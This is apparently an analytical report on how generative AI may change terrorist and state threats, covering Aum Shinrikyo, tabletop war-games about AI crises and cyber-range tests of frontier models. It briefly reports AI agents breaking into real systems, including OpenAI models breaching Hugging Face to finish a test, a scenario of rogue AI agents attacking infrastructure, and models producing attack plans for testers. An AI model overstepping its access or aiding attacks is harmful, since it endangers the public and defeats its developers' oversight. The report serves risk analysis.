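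*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published in the journal CTC Sentinel in May 2026, finds that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and easier to scale, but finds little evidence that it significantly improves operational ability. Many of the feared attacks remain hypothetical, and speculative worst cases often shape the discussion more than what terrorists have done.

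Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, who study how the Islamic State innovates, also warn against a "pandemonium" narrative, although they think AI is bound to be misused. They describe al-Qaeda and the Islamic State as highly decentralised. A scenario in which "the Islamic State adopts AI" is therefore too vague. The writer has to say which branch adopts it, because a branch that runs a media operation would use a model differently from one that fights an army.

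The argument about cheap and reliable tools is good evidence about typical attacks but weaker evidence about the worst ones. The 80 percent figure is a share of attacks, not deaths, and a catastrophe would by definition be unusual. The hijackers of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people with a method that few others had tried.

A group's preferred method can also change when its tools improve. Suppose a group can choose between a familiar method that works 60 percent of the time and causes 20 casualties when it does, and an unfamiliar one that works 2 percent of the time and causes 500. The familiar method causes 12 casualties per attempt on average and the unfamiliar one 10. If an AI model raises the unfamiliar method's chance of success from 2 to 4 percent, its average rises to 20. That small improvement would be enough to make a group that cared only about the average switch. Most groups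 probably care about other things too. A group that can make only one attempt may still prefer the method that usually works, and it would also have to weigh the risk of arrest during the unfamiliar method's longer preparation.

Gradual adoption can still be fast. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of conflicts that don't directly involve the great powers, reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, then reached 260 in the first half of 2023. Drones were cheap, available and easy to adapt, as the specialists would have predicted. The skill that has spread so far is human, with no sign that it came from AI, but an AI model on a phone also meets those three criteria.

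The same study uses a formula that helps to show what the two camps disagree about:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

It predicts that AI help with planning will raise the attempt rate and the success rate more than severity, because major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate by half, expected harm would triple even if no attack were worse than past ones. Byman and Subrahmanian could accept that result and still call the change cumulative. Casper's team has to show that severity or the success rate of the rarest attacks will also rise.

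### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test case for what a well-resourced and motivated group can still lack. In the early 1990s, it had thousands of members, an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars in assets, and graduates in chemistry, biology and medicine. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming and wanted weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

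The cult tried several times to spread disease or toxins, but nobody is known to have died as a result. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin were deadlier. In June 1994, an attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people, one of whom died years later. In March 1995, the attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people by the usual count, severely injured about 50, and sent thousands to hospital. The subway attack would only narrowly pass the pre-mortem's threshold, and it fell far short of what the cult had wanted.

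*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum Shinrikyo to argue that similar groups could do much more damage with guidance from an AI model. This would follow if lack of knowledge had been the main thing holding the cult back, but its history suggests a mixture of causes.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Could a model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The biological programme produced nothing that worked, and the cult seems not to have understood why. | Knowledge and practical skill | Probably with the knowledge, less with skill that people gain only by doing the work |
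| A factory meant to make sarin in enormous quantities had accidents and never reached that scale. | Engineering knowledge and management | In part |
| Asahara valued loyalty, and his changing wishes set the priorities. | Organisation | Hardly, unless he accepted advice he didn't want to hear |
| The cult prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. | Organisation and outside pressure | A little, by saving time |

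The cult's biological programme provides most of the support for the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If a member could have asked a patient expert what was going wrong, the cult might have stopped wasting its effort. But its biologists already had access to libraries and universities, and more information doesn't always help people who can't tell whether their own work has succeeded. Uplift trials can test how far a model can replace laboratory practice.

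The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government, sent the 2001 anthrax letters by himself. If so, one trained man with access to a secure laboratory killed more people with germs than Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy cult with its own scientists. He had no organisation to manage and already had the skill and the materials. An AI model does not give an outsider the materials or, at least directly, access to a secure laboratory.

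A model could also affect the organisational failures by reducing the number of people needed. Aum needed an organisation partly because it needed many kinds of expert. If a model supplied some of the expertise, a smaller group could attempt the same project, with fewer rivalries and fewer people who might talk to the police. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* similarly argues that AI combines the flexibility of a human adviser with the secrecy of working alone. The smaller group would still need money for premises and equipment, and people to do the physical work, both of which Aum had.

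Aum also had luck that a later group might not have. Japanese authorities were reluctant to investigate a registered religion, and after the Matsumoto attack the police first suspected an innocent resident. A scenario writer who gives a modern group Aum's money and a good model should also decide whether the authorities would leave it alone for years, as they did Aum.

The cult Aum illustrates a weakness in descriptions of attackers that record only resources. Zhang's threat-actor taxonomy would place Aum in the top tier for organisation, money and time, but would not show that its leader ignored his experts. Aum is only one case, so it cannot establish how much knowledge matters in general.

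### Aims and limits

Asahara wanted mass death, which makes Aum a poor model for most armed groups. An insurgency that holds territory collects taxes, recruits fighters and settles disputes there, which it can do only if the population at least tolerates it. It also expects to govern that territory after the war. A contagious disease would kill its own fighters and supporters, and a long blackout would shut down hospitals in the towns it hopes to rule. The government's army also knows roughly where the insurgents are and can retaliate.

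If a scenario includes a harm as large as the nineteen-day blackout, its writer must therefore explain why these limits failed. The group might be losing the war and have little support left to protect. A faction might act without the leadership's consent, or the foreign patron might not care about the population. The victims might also live far away, in places the insurgents don't hope to govern. The Islamic State, for example, organised or inspired attacks in Europe while it ruled cities in Iraq and Syria.

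Aims limit only what a group intends. Software that spreads by itself may reach hospitals that the attackers wanted to spare.

Small cells have no territory to lose and do not depend on taxpayers, but many claim to act for a wider public and want its approval, which gives them a reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. Others have narrow targets. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in CTC Sentinel, describes an attack in which someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". No court had established the allegations when the article appeared. The article treats such cases as a sign that AI may be a motive for violence as well as a tool, and notes that research on AI and terrorism has rarely covered such attackers. Scenarios built around who would use a model will leave these attackers out, even though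 an attack on a data centre or a power line could do a great deal of damage.

A large organisation also restrains its most extreme members, because others have to agree to the plan or at least keep quiet about it. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI, together with better robots and sensors, to let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. If he is right, an attack will need the consent of fewer people. Suppose one person in a million wants mass death and would act on it. A country of 50 million would have 50 such people. Thirty of them would almost never come together in one place to form a plot, but any of the 50 could attempt an attack that needs only one person. Most would still fail, for some of the reasons Aum did. Fishman's forecast, however, is about targeted violence rather than mass death.

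### The argument that conventional attacks are neglected

The pre-mortem covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but not attacks with the guns, bombs and vehicles that terrorists mostly use. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI developers make the same omission and should take conventional attacks as seriously as weapons of mass destruction. In its main example, militants who have captured a machine gun use AI to translate instructions into Bambara, a language of Mali, and learn to operate and maintain the weapon. Their next attack goes better and they capture more weapons, which AI also helps them to use. The article says the same could happen with tanks and anti-aircraft systems, both of which the Islamic State captured in large numbers in 2014 and 2015.

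There is some evidence that insurgents have begun to use frontier AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to operate captured weapons, improve its bombs, study failed attacks and protect its secrets. Juelich says that none of this has reached the level of a catastrophic attack, but that small gains can add up to new abilities.

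Interviews with former members are valuable because few outsiders could observe any of this. They are weaker evidence of how much AI contributed, since a fighter who used a model and then won a battle cannot know what would have happened without it. Juelich also co-wrote the pre-mortem, so the two works are not fully independent. Her findings fit the gradual view surprisingly well, though. In his editor's note to her article, Byman says that Boko Haram has used AI to make itself more deadly.

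Juelich also reports that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The office said in November 2026 that all four had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities, when its investigators asked. The companies behind these models can monitor their users. Either they do not use the full set of safeguards that Casper describes, or the safeguards work less well for ordinary violence than for biology. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, found a similar weakness across more than 130 models. Three in five failed its test, though the test did not measure whether anyone could act on the answers.

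Government testing may have the same gap. Microsoft has agreements with the British and American AI institutes to test frontier models for dangers such as criminal misuse. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the agreements do not appear to treat extremism as a separate threat. If a model taught militants to use a captured gun and they killed sixty people with it, the incident would also, on a plain reading, fall outside the American state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, for the same reasons as the blackout.

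Anthropic has measured what its models can do with conventional weapons and military targeting, so "neglected" is slightly too strong. Juelich cites Anthropic's finding that models could do some tasks that had required scarce, highly trained experts.

Developers have a practical reason to treat conventional weapons differently from chemical ones. Hardly anyone has an innocent need for detailed help with a nerve agent, but soldiers, mechanics, translators and journalists ask about weapons and vehicles every day. A model that refused all their questions would lose many legitimate users and deprive militants of little, since much of the information is in manuals. Looking for patterns of use seems more sensible than refusing single questions, because a single request can look harmless. Juelich gives the example of motorcycle jumping, which fighters practised to cross defensive trenches.

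How much attention conventional attacks deserve also depends on how analysts weigh frequent harm against rare disaster. Suppose AI help adds 200 deaths a year to an insurgency. A one in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people adds an average of 100 deaths a year, half as many as the insurgency. If the rare attack would kill 10 million, it adds an average of 10,000 deaths a year, 50 times as many. Both estimates of the rare attack are guesses, while the insurgency is already killing people.

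Many small gains can also add up to a catastrophe that isn't visible in any single incident. An insurgency that keeps winning battles and capturing weapons may eventually take the capital and gain the resources of a government. Scenario writers who define catastrophe by the deaths in one incident will miss this possibility.

### Can warnings create the threat?

Some critical security scholars object to how officials present the whole subject. They examined guidance on AI that the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre wrote with the UN's crime research institute, and they argue that the way such documents imagine AI is political and reflects the position of the people who write them. In their account, officials first describe AI as extraordinarily powerful, then infer a threat from terrorists who have it, and this threat helps to justify giving AI to counterterrorism agencies. The scholars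 conclude that the documents help create the threat that officials claim only to describe. This argument does not require denying that terrorists use chatbots.

Governments have acted on an imagined threat before. After September 2001, the Bush administration feared that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda. The anthrax letters added to the fear because they contained Islamist slogans, though the FBI later traced them to an American government scientist. The administration then invaded Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* estimates that about 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in the invasion and the civil war. In the same period, terrorists experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality.

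The same article nevertheless takes the present warnings more seriously because they come from the leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. Company leaders know their models better than anyone outside, but this is a weaker reason to trust their warnings than it seems, because warning that a model is powerful also promotes the product. However, Breaking Defense points out that a major attack could turn an already sceptical public further against AI, so companies also have a reason to play the danger down.

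The usual reply to the critics is that governments have to act before a terrorist group first causes a catastrophe with AI, because waiting for that evidence means waiting until people have died. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) cites the "failure of imagination" that the official commission on the September 2001 attacks blamed for the lack of preparation. Analysts told Semafor that the global jihadist movement is now too fractured to mount an attack that sophisticated, but that new technologies create equally dangerous threats.

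The reply justifies writing scenarios, but the same reasoning would justify preparing for any imaginable disaster, so it is not enough to decide how much to spend or which freedoms to restrict. It makes sense to demand more evidence for measures that do more harm if the threat proves imaginary. Testing a model before release, or stocking fuel at hospitals, costs fairly little and helps against other dangers too. Searching everyone's messages for signs of radicalisation greatly reduces privacy even if no attack ever comes. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to strengthen both terrorism and counterterrorism, and they recognise the risk to civil liberties.

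Casper and his colleagues wrote the pre-mortem's nine predictions so that events could prove them wrong, unlike an official's warning that terrorists will "eventually" use AI for mass murder. This partly answers the critics, but the predictions are about how the first major attack will happen, so they cannot be checked until there is one.

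## What is learned when a scenario is played as a game?

When a scenario is played as a tabletop game, the players decide what the ministers do, instead of the author. The author may then discover that the ministers don't know who can give a certain order, or that two of them would give opposite orders. A game needs only a dozen people and an afternoon, and it can be run before any attack happens.

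### How a game runs

RAND's "Day After AGI" games are the largest published series about AI crises. RAND had earlier used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation and then attacks on information systems, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts. The AI games run on a platform called Infinite Potential. They last two hours, and players don't need to prepare.

In the standard version, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments advise the president on security. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

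1. **Opening crisis:** an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news, and answers questions.
2. **Roles:** each player speaks for one office and its interests, without imitating the person who holds it.
3. **Decisions:** the players work out what the crisis means, discuss options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course to the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.
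4. **New information:** a second briefing moves the story forward, usually for the worse, and the players decide again.
5. **Debrief:** the players judge their first decisions with hindsight. In some games they also work backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done earlier.

A notetaker records which questions the decisions depended on, which capabilities the players wanted, and which plans, or "playbooks", they wished already existed. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several games and publish after-action reports, mostly under the title *Infinite Potential*. Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, which works out at 13 or 14 players per game.

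The education site PolicyEd defines a wargame as having human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules, and outcomes with consequences that motivate them. RAND's games are weak on consequences because RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so a foolish decision in the first turn need not make the second any worse.

### Who did it?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games played with the Robot Insurgency scenario. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The first briefing doesn't identify the attacker. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through networks worldwide.

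The players couldn't tell a hostile human attacker from a malfunctioning AI. In all four games they argued about who was responsible, and their answers led to incompatible policies. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

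A small example shows why the answer matters so much. The numbers are invented and stand for the damage each choice leads to.

| Response | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 80 | 20 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | 45 | 45 |

If p is the chance that China did it, the expected damage is 100 − 80p for confronting China and 20 + 60p for cooperating. Cooperation is best when p is below about 0.42, confrontation is best above about 0.69, and waiting is best in between. Two ministers who put the chance at 40 and 70 percent would therefore recommend opposite policies. At 50 percent, waiting is best, with an expected damage of 45. A reliable answer would cut that to 20 whoever was guilty, a reduction of 25, so an investigation would not be worth waiting for if the damage grew by more than 25 before it finished.

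The players also looked for responses that would help against any attacker. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

According to Smith and colleagues, players asked for the ability to find an AI agent's origin or owner and, separately, the ability to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Investigators who traced the agents to a laboratory in Shanghai would still not know whether anyone there had ordered the attack or had lost control of an experiment.

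A real case came close to this in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that, to complete a cybersecurity test, its models had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI explained what its models had done, but a hostile government would have good reason to stay silent or call its attack an accident.

The four games can't show whether real investigators would do better than the players at identifying the attacker. RAND left the attacker's identity out of the first briefing and supplied it in the second, so no player could have worked it out. The players did find that they couldn't settle on a response without knowing who the attacker was.

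### The Societal Warfare games

RAND ran seven two-hour games with the Societal Warfare scenario between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, many Americans are angry about jobs lost to AI and worried about its safety. China exploits these grievances with a coordinated influence campaign, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again played the Principals Committee. The scenario is closer to misuse by a hostile state than Robot Insurgency is, although China's campaign is about AI as much as it uses AI.

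RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in these games struggled to decide who was behind events, and what to do about it, while a decision would still have been useful. Attribution was difficult because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack overlapped. For example, local people with a real complaint might gather outside a data centre, encouraged by a foreign online account, while someone else cuts the power.

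The players also doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough against a campaign this fast. RAND recommends preparing "asymmetric" responses, which don't simply answer an attack in kind, developing clear strategies for escalation, and forming partnerships with AI developers before any crisis. Allies could help identify the attacker and respond jointly, but the players thought the mechanisms for this were still missing.

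The third difficulty was coordination between the federal government and the states. State and local officials may be the first to encounter the campaign, and may have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems under attack. RAND recommends deciding in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state borders. The recommendation is plausible, but every role in the game was federal, and RAND's description of the players mentions no state or local officials. A governor's emergency manager might have said that the states already have a procedure and that the federal government ignores it.

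Players also concluded that hostile messages succeed because the people they target already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This finding has weaker support. No member of the public took part, and the scenario's writers had already decided that the campaign would work. The claim may well be true, but testing it would require surveys and experiments with real messages.

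### Where players disagreed

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first after-action report, was published in October 2025 and covers six games with the Two Moonshots scenario. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have achieved it already and asks for government support. The report found that players' recommendations depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The players all had the same briefing, so a different group could have produced a different recommendation.

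*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games of the Viral Uplift scenario, with 119 participants in total. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players had to consider whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and to choose between restricting AI models and concentrating on particular dangerous actors. They gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. These would help against an accident as well as an attack, so a government could pay for them before it settles the other questions.

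In three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty senior officials played a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks. The criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the cabinet's own government had funded. In the second turn, an open-weight rival appeared that was just as capable and had few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials taking part had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on its developer's account. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. A planner could have predicted the missing threshold from a list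 of procedures, but would have been more likely to overlook the embarrassment of that admission.

RAND has also brought together 17 games played between October 2025 and February 2026, all held or set in Europe, to find out what Europe would need in such crises. In a broader collection of 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, RAND examined what players thought they would need if public legitimacy, the economy and technical control all began to fail. Two of the broader collection's five scenarios are about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The two collections may share some games, so adding their totals could count those games twice.

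### Rivals at the table

In RAND's standard game, all the players advise the same president, and China's actions are scripted. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Britain began to develop in 2018, rival teams play the United States, China and AI companies, all racing to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which amount to almost 200 hours of play.

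Espionage was widespread, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Races tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often cheated on them.

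These results are directly relevant to scenarios about hostile states because players chose to steal and cheat without a script telling them to. But the game starts as a race, and players who are allowed to steal will probably consider it. One of the game's stated purposes is also to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The evidence is what the three lead facilitators told an independent specialist they had seen. They say they became significantly more concerned about a race leading to war over their years of running games, but repeatedly watching an outcome can make it feel more likely even when the rules partly produce it.

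In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a game about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Members of two House committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then moved to software the Americans had left exposed.

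The rules explain part of this. Suppose each side has 30 tokens, and the defender puts three on every target. An attacker who sees this can put six on each of five targets, win all five and ignore the rest. Any competent attacker would concentrate its tokens, whatever its doctrine. To learn about China in particular, CSIS would have to compare the agent's choices with those of an agent that had never seen a Chinese document.

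### Workshops and company exercises

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible states of AI in 2030. The exercise was closer to a seminar than a game. The organisers wanted participants to consider each future's consequences and possible responses, whereas RAND wants its players to make decisions under pressure.

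*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, bases its five scenarios on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In the mildest scenario, "AI Stall", AI stays near its current level and misuse is the main danger. In "Hyperpower", one actor controls a superintelligence and the danger is global tyranny. The paper's recommendations include checks against capture by a chief executive, a political or military leader, or a single country. That danger is hard to raise in a game played entirely around the president's table, because the president may be the attacker.

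The Ottawa participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so officials can admit weaknesses they would deny in public. But readers can't tell whether a worry came from an intelligence officer or from someone selling AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also drew their main messages from both the discussion and earlier literature, so it is hard to know how much the discussion added.

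In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately playing out the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes the danger as a rogue AI, but the Axios text, reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), also mentions a bad actor who finds unexpected uses for available models.

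The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but struggle to do so, and much of the work is about how to educate members of Congress. Such an exercise may prepare a company to argue about regulation without preparing it to help a city whose water has stopped. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios that "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to 12 months, but nothing in the account suggests that they learned this from the exercises. The companies haven't published results that outsiders could compare with RAND's.

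### What kind of evidence this is

China attacked in all seven Societal Warfare games because RAND had written the attack into the scenario. The results are therefore not evidence of how likely China is to launch such an attack, and running more games would not change that. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

Games are much better at finding gaps. Even a single game is useful if it shows that people who have run departments can't agree on who may order a data centre to shut down. A lawyer would still have to check whether the power exists, because the players may not know about it, but could do so in a day. If the power is missing, legislators have a gap to fix, and if it exists, officials need training.

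Lists of desired capabilities deserve more caution. A player can ask for disease surveillance, backup power and a secure telephone network all at once, without having to give anything up. The tokens in the CSIS game at least forced players to leave something undefended. RAND could similarly give its players a budget at the debrief and make them choose.

### Small and selected groups

Robot Insurgency had 50 players in its four games. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then widened the list through other agencies and personal recommendations. People who dismiss the idea of AI crises are less likely to be recommended for such a game or to agree to spend an afternoon playing it.

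RAND keeps the game short, runs it often and varies the groups. In the third Robot Insurgency game, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth had government experience. Every group worried about attribution, so the concern is unlikely to be specific to one profession. Only two groups discussed how the public would react, and only one pointed out that the AI might have compromised ordinary communications. That last point may be as important as attribution, but it depended on someone thinking of it, so one perceptive player can be more useful than a consensus for finding gaps.

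Agreement across a few games is also weaker evidence than it looks. If only 47 percent of all possible groups would raise an issue, four independent groups would still all raise it about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Seven groups would all raise it equally often if 65 percent of possible groups would. So even a unanimous result in four games doesn't reliably show that most officials would say the same. Adding players to each group hardly helps, because people in the same room influence one another. The 119 participants in Viral Uplift are closer to ten observations than to 119.

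### The designer's hand

A designer chooses the crisis, the facts in the briefing, the players' options and when they learn the truth. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because people often describe that risk as very large. If the second briefing had blamed terrorists, players would have asked for other things, and probably not for advice on a rogue AI's psychology. RAND pays for the games from its own income and gifts from donors such as Good Ventures and Longview, and says that donors have no influence over its findings.

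Designers have several partial remedies. RAND uses dedicated notetakers, with a standard template in the Societal Warfare games, and sends its reports to reviewers. CIGI let participants comment on a draft. Intelligence Rising brought in an outsider to question its facilitators. These measures help ensure that the published account matches what participants said, but they do less to address how the scenario influenced them. To address that, a designer has to change the scenario and run the game again.

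### Playing it again

RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between games to sharpen the discussion. This probably made the later games better, but it also meant the four groups didn't face exactly the same problem. The security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) argues that games designed with the scientific method in mind can build up knowledge about which courses of action work, but that few designers have taken this approach.

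Smith and colleagues plan future games in which players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or may start with better-protected infrastructure. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without fast attribution, and changed nothing else, it could test whether attribution settles the players' argument. Perhaps players would still disagree about whether to trust the attribution. That result would be more surprising than another group asking for better attribution, and it would affect how much a government should spend on attribution.

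An AI agent can play the adversary thousands of times, far more than any group of former officials would. CSIS wants agencies to run such games repeatedly with different warning times and attack sequences, and wants Congress to test draft laws against them. People would still have to play the other side in each game, unless agents played that too. If the agent misrepresents how Beijing thinks about risk, every game will contain the same mistake, so the results can be consistent and still wrong.

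## What evidence do the scenarios rest on?

The invented blackout is possible only if three claims are true: a model can get into a grid operator's control systems, it can help the separatists do something they could not have done with other tools, and a group like theirs would try. Most studies address only one of these claims, so strong evidence that models can get into control systems can make a whole scenario look better supported than it is.

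### What models can do on a practice network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

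AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is the closest test to the blackout because its target is an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper on the two ranges, reports that models got further when given more computing power, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

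Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even 7 percent could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because 20 independent attempts at that rate would have about a three in four chance of at least one success.

AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

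The fictional separatists have at least $50,000, enough for almost 300 such runs, so the price would hardly stop them. Lack of access might, because both Astra models are closed and AISI tested them with their safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have.

How long that protection lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI tests from July 2026 in which open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. A long test run cost $1.19 with one open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. If the lag stayed the same, a group could download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra in 2027. AISI warned, however, that its results could not predict whether open models would improve as suddenly as the newest closed ones did.

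### Why a solved range is not an attack

In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts inside the network, so the tests leave out the first break-in. Nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The tests cover only part of the intrusion stage in the four-stage table for the blackout. They don't measure whether the group could stay hidden until January, or keep the power off for more than a week once it had control. Cooling Tower's 3 out of 10 isn't the chance of intrusion for the table, because it measures a different event.

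Zero Energy was more realistic and had automated protection on its computers, but it still had no security team or AI system to respond to alerts. AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The whole network was on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

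Other differences made the test harder than real life, since the simulated company had no careless employees or forgotten old machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

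AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the model, a larger budget or expert direction could all improve the results. AISI's description is reasonable for the task it set, but the result may not be a floor for real attacks, because a good security team might stop the same model on the first day.

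In 2026, AI agents belonging to Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of company and government systems in Australia and the United States, according to the Harvard Gazette. In one of these cases, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. These cases are better evidence of capability than any test on a cyber range, because the targets were real. But they happened because developers failed to control their agents, so they aren't evidence of how much a model helps people who mean harm.

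### Biology and the trouble with ruling things out

Biological weapons have no equivalent of a cyber range, because a full test would mean letting a model release a disease. Developers therefore mostly test models' knowledge. In August 2025, OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with its best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks.

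A high score on such a test shows that the model can answer questions experts wrote, but not that a beginner would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer or have the necessary manual skill.

Developers have to decide whether a model crosses the thresholds in their safety frameworks before the evidence is settled. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Two months later, it withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of the risk of cyberattacks.

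A developer may apply stricter safeguards solely because it can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. That decision does not establish that the model has the capability. A scenario writer should record it as an open question, especially if the scenario depends on the model having it.

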